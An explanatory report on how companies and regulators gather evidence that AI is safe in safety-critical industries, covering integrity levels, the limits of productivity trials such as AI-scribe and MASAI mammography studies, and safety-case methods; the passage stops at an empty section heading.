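# Evidence for the safe deployment of AI in safety-critical, regulated industries

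## Safety-critical industries and what AI changes for them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause comparably serious damage. Examples include aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear reactors. The industries that build and run these systems are also regulated. By law, a company must show that its activity is safe, and a public authority can stop the activity if the company falls short. In Great Britain, for example, only a company with a site licence may operate a nuclear reactor. The licence carries 36 conditions, and breaching one is an offence punishable by an unlimited fine or prison, according to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

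Hospitals, airlines, carmakers, banks and nuclear operators now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) in such systems. Most of this AI is built with machine learning, in which a computer derives a program's behavior from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Before relying on it, they need assurance, a term engineers use for both justified confidence that a system has a stated property and the work of obtaining that confidence. Engineers developed their assurance methods for hand-written software, and these methods are poorly suited to learned software.

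The five industries differ in what goes wrong and how often. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts American road deaths at about 40,000 a year, a little over ten for every billion miles driven, so carmakers have a long record to measure against. Severe nuclear accidents are so rare that operators have little history for estimating their likelihood. In medicine, harm often reaches one patient at a time and can be hard to tell apart from the illness. In banking, the harm is mainly financial. Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless class the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and the banking crisis of 2008 as system failures, alongside Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In such failures, parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody anticipated, sometimes while each part is working as intended.

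### Hazard, risk and the limits of use

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of water on a staircase, which is a hazard because someone could slip on it. The risk depends on both the chance of a fall and how serious the injury would be.

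A company can eliminate risk only by stopping the activity, so regulators use the concept of tolerable risk, which society agrees to live with in return for some benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation distinguishes this from acceptable risk, since an operator must keep a tolerable risk under review and reduce it further when it can. Most nuclear activities fall into the tolerable class. British law requires the operator to adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be.

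People's tolerance of harm may also depend on who or what causes it. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby infer from this that driverless cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. One executive's remark is weak evidence for such a high target, but a carmaker would be unwise to assume that beating the human average will be enough.

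Any judgment about a system's risk holds only under stated operating conditions: the people, places, inputs, weather and tasks that the safety claim covers. For example, a claim about a car that drives itself on dry highways in daylight does not cover the same car on a snowy lane at night. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes the term from automated driving and applies it to AI in general.

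Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in real use. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) illustrates the difference with an old accident at a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was supposed to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The plant's engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers thought the term meant the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Verification would have found nothing wrong, because the software did what its programmers had specified.

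Specification mistakes are common. In a British study of 34 control-system incidents, investigators traced 44 percent mainly to the specification and 15 percent to design and implementation (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2022).

### Integrity levels: more evidence for worse harm

Regulators expect more evidence for a flight control computer than for a seat-back screen. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large airplanes, sets the highest acceptable probability of each failure according to its severity.

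| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

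The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from an objective of less than one accident per ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes, as a round number rather than an actual count, that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the objective equally among them gives each a limit of one per billion hours.

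Many other industries grade their safety functions by integrity level. IEC 61508, a general standard with versions for process plants, machinery and nuclear power, defines four levels. A level 1 function cuts a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a level 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If a machine without protection would kill someone about once in ten years, a level 1 function that cuts the risk 80-fold would reduce this to about once in 800 years.

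These numbers suit hardware better than software. Electronic parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software fails because of design mistakes, and the same failure recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do. Developers cannot test a complex system enough to find every mistake, so the FAA lets them rely on a disciplined development process, which must be stricter when the possible harm is worse. Similarly, the greater the initial risk, the more rigorously HSE requires a company to show that it has done enough.

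### How engineers assure conventional software

The discipline begins with a written requirement, which engineers derive by analyzing the hazards. In one of the IEC's examples, a pressure vessel might burst, so a valve should open within two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. Engineers refine the requirement into a specification, which fixes the output for every permitted input, and then into code. At each step they record the link back to the step before. This traceability lets a reviewer start at a line of code and find the requirement it serves.

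In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the NASA researcher Goodloe states the goal in logical form. Let ψ be the starting conditions, S the program and φ the requirement. The program is correct if, whenever S starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true. Because φ states exactly what should happen, testers also know what counts as a failure.

Testers then run the program and measure how much of its code the tests exercise. The valve program contains a decision about whether the pressure is at least 2.6 bar, so they need one test below that threshold and one at or above it. For the most critical aviation software, tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within it. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test may be missing or the code may serve no requirement. In the second case, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, developers must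 show that the extra code does no harm.

All of this rests on the assumption that the structure of the source code governs what the program does. Lennon and Ashmore (2017) state this assumption in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software* and observe that this structure has much less effect in a neural network.

### Why the method breaks for a learned function

To build a neural network that detects pedestrians, developers collect labeled images, choose the network's size and layout, and run a procedure that adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels well. The code that runs the finished network is mostly routine arithmetic. In Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm", because whether the network detects a child in a raincoat depends on the weights, which come from the images.

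The first difficulty is writing the requirement, because nobody knows how to specify, line by line, what a pedestrian looks like. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird for a program that sorts pictures of birds. Specifying a tumor on a scan poses the same problem. Developers often choose machine learning because they cannot specify the task, so telling them to write better requirements for the network does not help much.

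Machine learning also removes traceability. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot read meaning from a model's weights. A reviewer therefore cannot identify which weights make the car brake for a cyclist.

Coverage fails less visibly, because the score is still high. Every unit in the network takes part in processing every input, so a single test image can produce 100 percent coverage. Full coverage may therefore mean only that testers have run the network once, whereas in the valve program it means they have tried both sides of the decision.

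Developers can still test the network on images they kept out of training. This gives an error rate for similar images, but at best a statistical argument for others. If the data in use differ from the development data, which engineers call distribution shift, the measured rate may no longer apply. Researchers can state a few properties exactly. The best known is local robustness, which requires every image x within a small distance δ of a given image x₀ to receive the same label as x₀, or in symbols ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀). Automated tools can prove this for small networks, but the property does not require the label to be correct, so a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow can also satisfy it.

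Data can also crash conventional software. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that disabled 8.5 million Windows machines, many of them in hospitals, banks and airlines. CrowdStrike first explained, in Shaw's paraphrase, that it had validated its code months earlier and had released only data that night.

There is disagreement about how new the problem is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) (AUC is a common accuracy score) argues that operating systems and databases surprised their makers long before machine learning did, and that treating AI as unique led many developers to abandon requirements work. The criticism is fair, because a system with a learned part can still have exact requirements as a whole. Khlaaf gives an example from automated driving, where the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake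 or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. Engineers can write this requirement without defining what a cyclist looks like, although the car must still detect the cyclist to comply.

Some learned functions also perform tasks that engineers already know how to specify. One of Goodloe's examples is ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on maneuvers to avoid collisions. Engineers can build such a system by conventional means, so they can check a network's advice against a proper specification. The hardest cases are tasks such as perception, where the only specification is a large collection of examples. Older standards did not provide for such tasks, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) names the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 as one example. Aviation bodies have been drafting a separate process for machine learning.

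### Three kinds of AI system

"AI" covers systems that differ greatly in how much evidence a company can gather about them. The easiest to assess is a narrow fixed model, such as an image classifier that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. It takes one sort of input, returns one of a few answers and stays the same after release. A hospital can state the operating conditions, collect scans that represent them and count the errors. The FAA plans to start with such models, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, and an early example is a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it.

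A general-purpose language model is harder to assess for safety, even when it is used for only one task. Suppose a hospital uses one to draft discharge summaries from patients' notes. The input and output are free text, and a summary can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. For example, it may omit an allergy or contain a dose that no doctor prescribed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that analysts who used to ask what happens if an output is late, wrong or absent may now also have to ask what happens if it is a lie, biased or offensive. Khlaaf argues that nobody can evaluate the safety of a general model without defined operating conditions, because it has too many possible uses. Limiting the model to discharge summaries restores some of those conditions, but it does not specify what a good summary is. Much of what experienced doctors know about good summaries never reached the written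 records on which developers train such models.

An agent is harder still to test because it acts through other software, for example by ordering a blood test or changing a prescription. Each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, so testers have to judge whole sequences. An error can also take effect before anyone sees it. Shaw classifies software by the consequences of failure and the degree of automation. More automation makes it less likely that a person will notice a problem and step in. Letting the discharge tool change prescriptions increases both its automation and the consequences of its failure. She also warns that successful products tend to take on more duties, and the confidence people demand in them should rise accordingly.

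### Four questions for a buyer or regulator

Before a hospital installs any of these systems, or a regulator allows it to, they need answers to four questions. Companies usually answer them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

Evidence for safe deployment has to cover how the system can fail, how often it fails, and who will notice. The possible failures include mistaken requirements and bad interactions, as at the chemical reactor, as well as wrong outputs from the model. A failure rate means little without the operating conditions in which it was measured and the severity of the harm. A doctor who reads each draft may catch an invented dose, but an agent may send the order to the pharmacy before anyone checks it.

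Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA cautions against treating AI as a person and holds the people who design and develop the system accountable for it. In British nuclear power, the operator must demonstrate that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whoever supplied the software.

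## Why productivity results do not show safety

A hospital considering buying an AI tool will usually find more evidence about the time it saves than about the harm it might do. Productivity studies measure how long a task takes, how many tasks people finish, how satisfied they are, or how much time they believe they save. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) consider it natural to start with such measures in *AI Scribes*, an editorial on programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They accept that scribes probably save time in the clinics where researchers have tested them, but call the safety of scribes an "urgent unanswered question".

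To judge whether AI-written drafts are safe, a hospital would need to know how often a draft contains a serious error, how much harm the error could do, who would suffer it, and whether someone would catch it first. The time saved measures none of this. The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk. An AI scribe saves the physician time, but if it omits a drug the patient already takes, the patient may suffer a dangerous drug interaction, as Healthcare Dive points out.

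### How large a study has to be

Rare errors are also much harder to study than the time a task takes. Researchers usually choose a study's size so that it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none.

Suppose a tool cuts the average task time by 10 percent, and task times vary with a standard deviation of half the mean. The number of tasks needed in each group, with and without AI, is

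n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 390.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution quantiles for a test at the 5 percent level and 80 percent power. A department could collect 390 tasks in a few weeks.

Now suppose the tool also doubles the rate of a serious error, from p₁ = 1 in 10,000 tasks to p₂ = 2 in 10,000. The formula for comparing two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 235,000.

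This is about 600 times as many tasks, and researchers would still expect only about 24 errors in one group and 47 in the other. If the error were half as common, they would need about twice as many tasks.

| Serious errors without AI | Serious errors with AI | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | About 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |
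| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | About 2.35 million |

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a scribe trial at the University of Wisconsin in which clinicians saw a median of 50 patients a week. At that pace, 100 clinicians would need 47 weeks to produce 235,000 notes with the scribe, and another 100 would have to do the same without it. Someone would then have to check all 470,000 notes for errors. The number of notes needed is even higher, because one clinician's notes tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of independent notes.

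A lack of reported serious errors, which a vendor may cite, does not show that a system is safe. Even if people looked carefully for errors, an error-free run supports only an upper limit on the error rate, and that limit is low only if the run is very long.

### What the scribe trials measured

In a two-month trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual. Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time in their notes than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 percent). Those assigned to DAX spent 1.7 percent less, a difference that could easily be chance.

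The safety evidence is much thinner, consisting of one mild adverse event and a survey in which physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. On a five-point scale, the averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally". The researchers did not count errors in the notes themselves, so the trial cannot give an error rate for either scribe or the control group.

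Counting errors in the notes would have helped only with fairly common errors. Physicians used DAX in about 8,300 visits. If reviewers had checked all of those notes and an equal number from the control group, they could have detected a doubling in an error's rate only if the error normally occurred in at least about 1 in 350 notes. If an error occurs once in 10,000 notes, they would have expected to find fewer than one case in 8,300 notes.

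Afshar and Baumann's trial had 66 clinicians, a number chosen to detect changes in professional fulfillment and burnout. Clinicians spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour workday. The Wisconsin team also used a language model to score 7,966 notes, and accuracy averaged 4.44 on a five-point scale. This average is useful for comparing products or spotting a decline, but it is weak evidence of safety because a small number of notes could still contain a wrong dose.

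A smaller project at the University of California, Davis, came closer to providing the evidence a safety claim needs. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. They rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3 percent, contained an error they rated a serious or imminent risk. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another gave an improper dose. With only 19 cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 3 and 8 percent, and the physicians were volunteers who rated drafts of their own visits.

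The pilot also collected some evidence on whether physicians caught the errors. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, physicians left 14.9 percent unchanged. They may have read some of these notes closely and found them correct, so this figure is not a rate of missed errors. The pilot did not measure how many serious errors remained in the notes after physicians signed them, which is the number a hospital most needs.

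Any such number would depend on the rules for counting errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models check the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of the notes. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations in consultations held by telephone. A physician on the team, who did not know the models' verdicts, agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings. But when the researchers gave one of the models a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79 percent. A buyer comparing two vendors' error rates therefore has to know how each vendor counted, and a survey answer of "occasionally" is vaguer than either rate.

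### Call centers and software development

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the best-known productivity studies outside medicine, followed 5,172 customer support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly.

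The study was designed to measure productivity and service quality, not serious harm. That was reasonable because a poor answer about software rarely injures anyone. But the 15 percent productivity gain does not show that a bank or hospital can safely use AI for a different purpose. The small decline among the best workers would also deserve a closer look there, because the hardest cases in safety-critical work often go to the most experienced people.

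Developers can be satisfied with an AI tool and believe it saves them time even when it slows them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

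That estimate of a slowdown is out of date. The evaluation organization METR, where Becker and colleagues did their work, began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that with AI, developers from the first experiment took 18 percent less time on tasks and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. In a later METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value, partly because people use AI for extra tasks that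 were not worth doing before.

None of these figures measures how often the resulting code fails in use. Becker and colleagues roughly compared the quality of the submitted code and found it similar with and without AI. But they had only a little over 100 tasks in each group, so they could have detected a doubling of serious defects only if about one in seven tasks done without AI had such a defect.

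### How a faster tool can do more harm

Average performance can improve while expected harm increases, because serious errors have little effect on the average but cause much of the harm. Expected harm is the frequency of each type of error multiplied by the damage it does, summed over all types.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 clinical notes written without AI, there are 5,000 minor errors and 10 serious ones. With an AI scribe, the minor errors fall to 3,000 and the serious ones rise to 20. Total errors fall by about 40 percent. But if a serious error does as much harm as 1,000 minor ones, expected harm rises by more than half, from the equivalent of 15,000 minor errors to 23,000. The same could happen with any tool that makes fewer minor errors but a few more serious ones, such as a scribe that never misspells a drug name but occasionally makes up a drug.

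The software industry may offer a real example. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per proposed code change had all grown several times faster than individual output. The data are observational, so they do not establish that AI caused these problems, but they suggest that a company tracking only individual output would have missed them.

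Physicians may also save some of the time by checking drafts less. UCLA's main measure was the time physicians spent writing in the record system. A scribe is meant to reduce that time by reducing typing, but the time can also fall if physicians read the draft less carefully, and the total does not separate the two.

A small drop in how carefully physicians check drafts can double the danger to patients. If the drafts that the Davis physicians checked were typical, about 530 in every 10,000 contain an error that could do serious harm. If physicians catch 99 percent of these errors, about 5 remain in the signed notes. If they hurry, or come to trust the scribe too much (automation bias), and catch 98 percent, about 11 remain. This change would appear as a further gain in a productivity study, and researchers would need about 44,000 notes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the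 increase in errors.

Careful checking makes a tool look less productive. When using AI in Becker and colleagues' experiment, developers spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If they had skipped that step, the slowdown would have shrunk from 19 percent to about 8 percent, but worse code would have reached their colleagues. Rebecca Andrews, a physician, told TechTarget that the time AI scribes save has been "replaced with the time that's required to review". If she is right about her own clinic, a small time saving there could mean that physicians are checking the scribes' output properly.

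### When saving time makes work safer

Supporters of these tools reasonably reply that tired and overloaded staff make mistakes too. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro insist that any evaluation weigh a scribe's new risks against existing ones, including errors from burnout and cognitive overload. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* found that work exhaustion among physicians with DAX fell by 0.32 points on a four-point scale compared with the control group, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

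A physician who is less exhausted may notice a symptom or have time to call a worried patient, and counting errors in notes would miss both benefits. This is a good reason to measure what happens to patients, but it does not justify assuming that the benefits outweigh the new errors.

AI notes also need to be compared with the notes clinicians already write. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians (UW Medicine, 2026). Human graders scored the AI notes lower in all ten areas of quality. However, the clinicians were working from recordings of standardized cases, and a physician at the end of a busy day might write a worse note.

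Whether AI scribes relieve staff depends on how their employer uses the time saved. In a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, the 1,809 who adopted scribes spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. They also saw about half an extra patient a week, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. That small increase is good for the patients who get appointments sooner, but a hospital that filled all the saved time with appointments could not also count on better-rested physicians. At Wisconsin, some of the gain has gone toward cutting costs by $4.4 million, as the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35.

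Waiting for better evidence also means that patients go without a tool that might help them. In many breast screening programs, for example, two radiologists read every mammogram. Most images show no cancer, radiologists are scarce, and the workload is likely to grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study.

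### The MASAI trial: workload and harm together

Swedish researchers tested whether AI could take over some of the work of reading mammograms without causing more missed cancers. Their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After a few exclusions, 53,043 were in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the AI group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

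Radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that they also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0 in the control group. These two results would have been enough for a study of productivity and output.

Finding more cancers does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the main outcome instead. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew later. If one reader misses dangerous cancers that two would have found, the number of interval cancers should rise.

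*Augmentation or erosion* describes a safety analysis that the team ran on the first 80,033 women, before the study ended. Detection had not declined at that point, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the final result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 cases and 93 cases. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

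MASAI, a non-inferiority trial, tested whether AI was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was a 20 percent increase in interval cancers, or about one more case for every 2,800 women. Whether that increase is small enough is a judgment about tolerable risk, not a statistical question. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed because the upper limit was below the 1.20 margin. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

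AI met the margin narrowly, and partly because the observed rate happened to favor it. If the two methods were equally good, a study with this many cases would meet the margin only about one time in five. The result also applies only to the setup tested, a Swedish screening program in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A clinic that let AI clear images on its own would need new evidence.

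The researchers could measure the workload as soon as the radiologists had finished reading, but they had to follow the women for about two years to count the interval cancers. The comparison was feasible only because interval cancers are fairly common, affecting about one woman in 570 in the control group. With some 53,000 women in each group, MASAI could have detected a doubling in the rate of a harm only if that rate started at about 1 in 2,250 or higher. No such trial could come close to testing aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion flight hours.

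## How evidence is assembled into a safety case

When a harm is too rare to measure in a trial, a company has to combine test results with other evidence, such as an analysis of the design, checks on the training data and records from use. It usually does this in a safety case. The company starts by stating a top claim about the system's safety and specifying the setting in which that claim holds. It then divides the top claim into sub-claims and explains why the top claim must be true if all the sub-claims are. It keeps dividing the sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a reviewer to check against a piece of evidence, such as a test report.

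Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators had checked compliance with detailed rules, which tend to lag behind new technology. Under the new approach, they set goals and each operator had to show how it met them. Other British industries followed after disasters, including offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

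According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed the explicit argument later, in the 1990s, and devised two ways of drawing it. In York's Goal Structuring Notation, rectangles contain the claims, parallelograms the reasoning and circles the evidence. Adelard's notation has similar elements, called claims, arguments and evidence. With either diagram, a reviewer can trace which claims depend on a given test result.

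### A worked example: urgent chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI tool that examines each new chest X-ray and moves those with urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung, to the front of the queue. Radiologists still read every X-ray. The top claim of the safety case might be that the tool is acceptably safe for deciding the order in which adult chest X-rays are read at this hospital. Whoever writes the safety case has to define "acceptably safe", for example as causing no more serious harm through delay than reading X-rays in order of arrival. They also have to state the setting, including the version of the model, the types of X-ray machine and the number of radiologists on duty.

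Every X-ray the tool moves forward delays others, because the tool does not shorten the queue. Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting, five of them urgent, and a radiologist reads one every three minutes. If the tool flags four of the urgent X-rays and ten others, the radiologist finishes all 14 within 42 minutes. But the urgent X-ray that the tool missed waits about 20 minutes longer, on average, than it would have without the tool. If more flagged X-rays arrive in the meantime, it waits even longer.

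Habli, Hawkins and colleagues turn such hazards into requirements, using the example of a satellite system that detects wildfires. Emergency services might miss a fire, so the system must identify 95 percent of the active fires its instrument captures. They might also send crews to a fire that does not exist, so false alerts must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. The X-ray tool needs similar limits on missed findings and false flags. A simplified safety case for the tool could have five sub-claims.

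| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements cover every important way the tool could harm a patient | A hazard analysis by radiologists, emergency staff and engineers | The team overlooked portable X-ray machines, whose images reach the queue by another route |
| The model flags at least 90 percent of urgent X-rays and few others | A test on the hospital's recent X-rays, which radiologists labeled without seeing the tool's output | Most test patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, and the model recognizes the drain |
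| No X-ray waits longer than a safe limit, even if the tool misses it | A simulation using a year of queue records, and tests of a rule that moves overdue X-rays forward | On holiday weekends so many X-rays are overdue that the rule no longer helps |
| Radiologists read unflagged X-rays as carefully as before | A study comparing missed findings with and without the tool | The study lasted two weeks, too short for radiologists to start relying on the tool |
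| Staff will notice a decline in performance and respond in time | A monthly check of unflagged X-rays, and a named person who can switch the tool off | The monthly sample contains too few urgent X-rays to reveal a decline |

If the team has missed a hazard, the tool can be unsafe even if the other four sub-claims are true. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attribute failures in modern aircraft to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the hazard was a fault in a single sensor. They write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify a system against its safety requirements.

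Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what a test measured from the claim the safety case needs. The hospital's test might show that the model flagged 470 of 500 urgent X-rays. The useful claim is that it will flag at least 90 percent of the urgent X-rays it is given in use, which follows only if those X-rays resemble the 500 in the test. If most of the test patients had chest drains, the score would be just as high, but the useful claim could be false.

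### Methods adapted to AI

The sub-claim about the model's detection rate needs its own detailed argument, because the rate depends on the data and the training. York researchers developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for making such arguments. Developers write a sub-argument for each of six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment.

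Habli and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a system that learned from patient records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The first version recommended a large change in 35 percent of 2,160 cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3 percent of the same cases. The researchers then added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

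λ × max(|ΔV| − 0.75, 0)

Here ΔV is the change in dose, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows with the size of larger ones. The researchers also gave the model information about relative changes in dose. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8 percent of cases, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. AMLAS helped the researchers trace a clinical hazard to a specific change in training.

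A model can meet its technical requirements and still do harm because of how people use it. In their balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument, Habli and colleagues therefore place the model's safety argument inside one for the whole system, which would include the radiologists and the rule for overdue X-rays. Both sit inside an ethical argument about whether benefits and risks are fairly distributed, a question missing from the table. If the model misses more urgent findings in women than in men, it will shorten men's waits at women's expense, even if average waits for urgent cases improve. The BIG argument also has a part for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot foresee every use. It is mainly a template, and Habli and colleagues say that case studies of actual AI systems are urgently needed.

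*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes another method, designed to make safety-case authors search for reasons their claims might be false, called defeaters. Anyone reviewing the argument can attach a defeater to a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. The authors must then refute it or openly accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay on record so that later reviewers can see whether someone has already considered the same doubt. The authors may stop searching when they cannot imagine any new information that would change their conclusion. This standard is demanding, but it depends on how hard they try to imagine such information.

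Some analysts measure confidence by the share of defeaters (doubts about the safety case) that have been resolved, according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). This can mislead, because a vendor that resolved nine trivial doubts but not the serious one about chest drains would score nine out of ten.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that lack the fixed specifications and stable designs that traditional safety cases assume. It classifies the types of claims, arguments and evidence these systems need and provides templates for recurring problems. One problem is the lack of an agreed right answer, as when radiologists disagree about which X-rays are urgent. A hospital may then be able to claim only that its AI tool for prioritising X-rays is no worse than current practice, which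 doesn't show that the tool is safe unless current practice has been shown to be safe. Another problem arises when a supplier updates the model without the hospital's control, leaving the hospital with evidence about a version it no longer uses. The paper's real-world case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it provides little evidence of how well the templates work when a failure could injure someone.

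### How confidence passes up the argument

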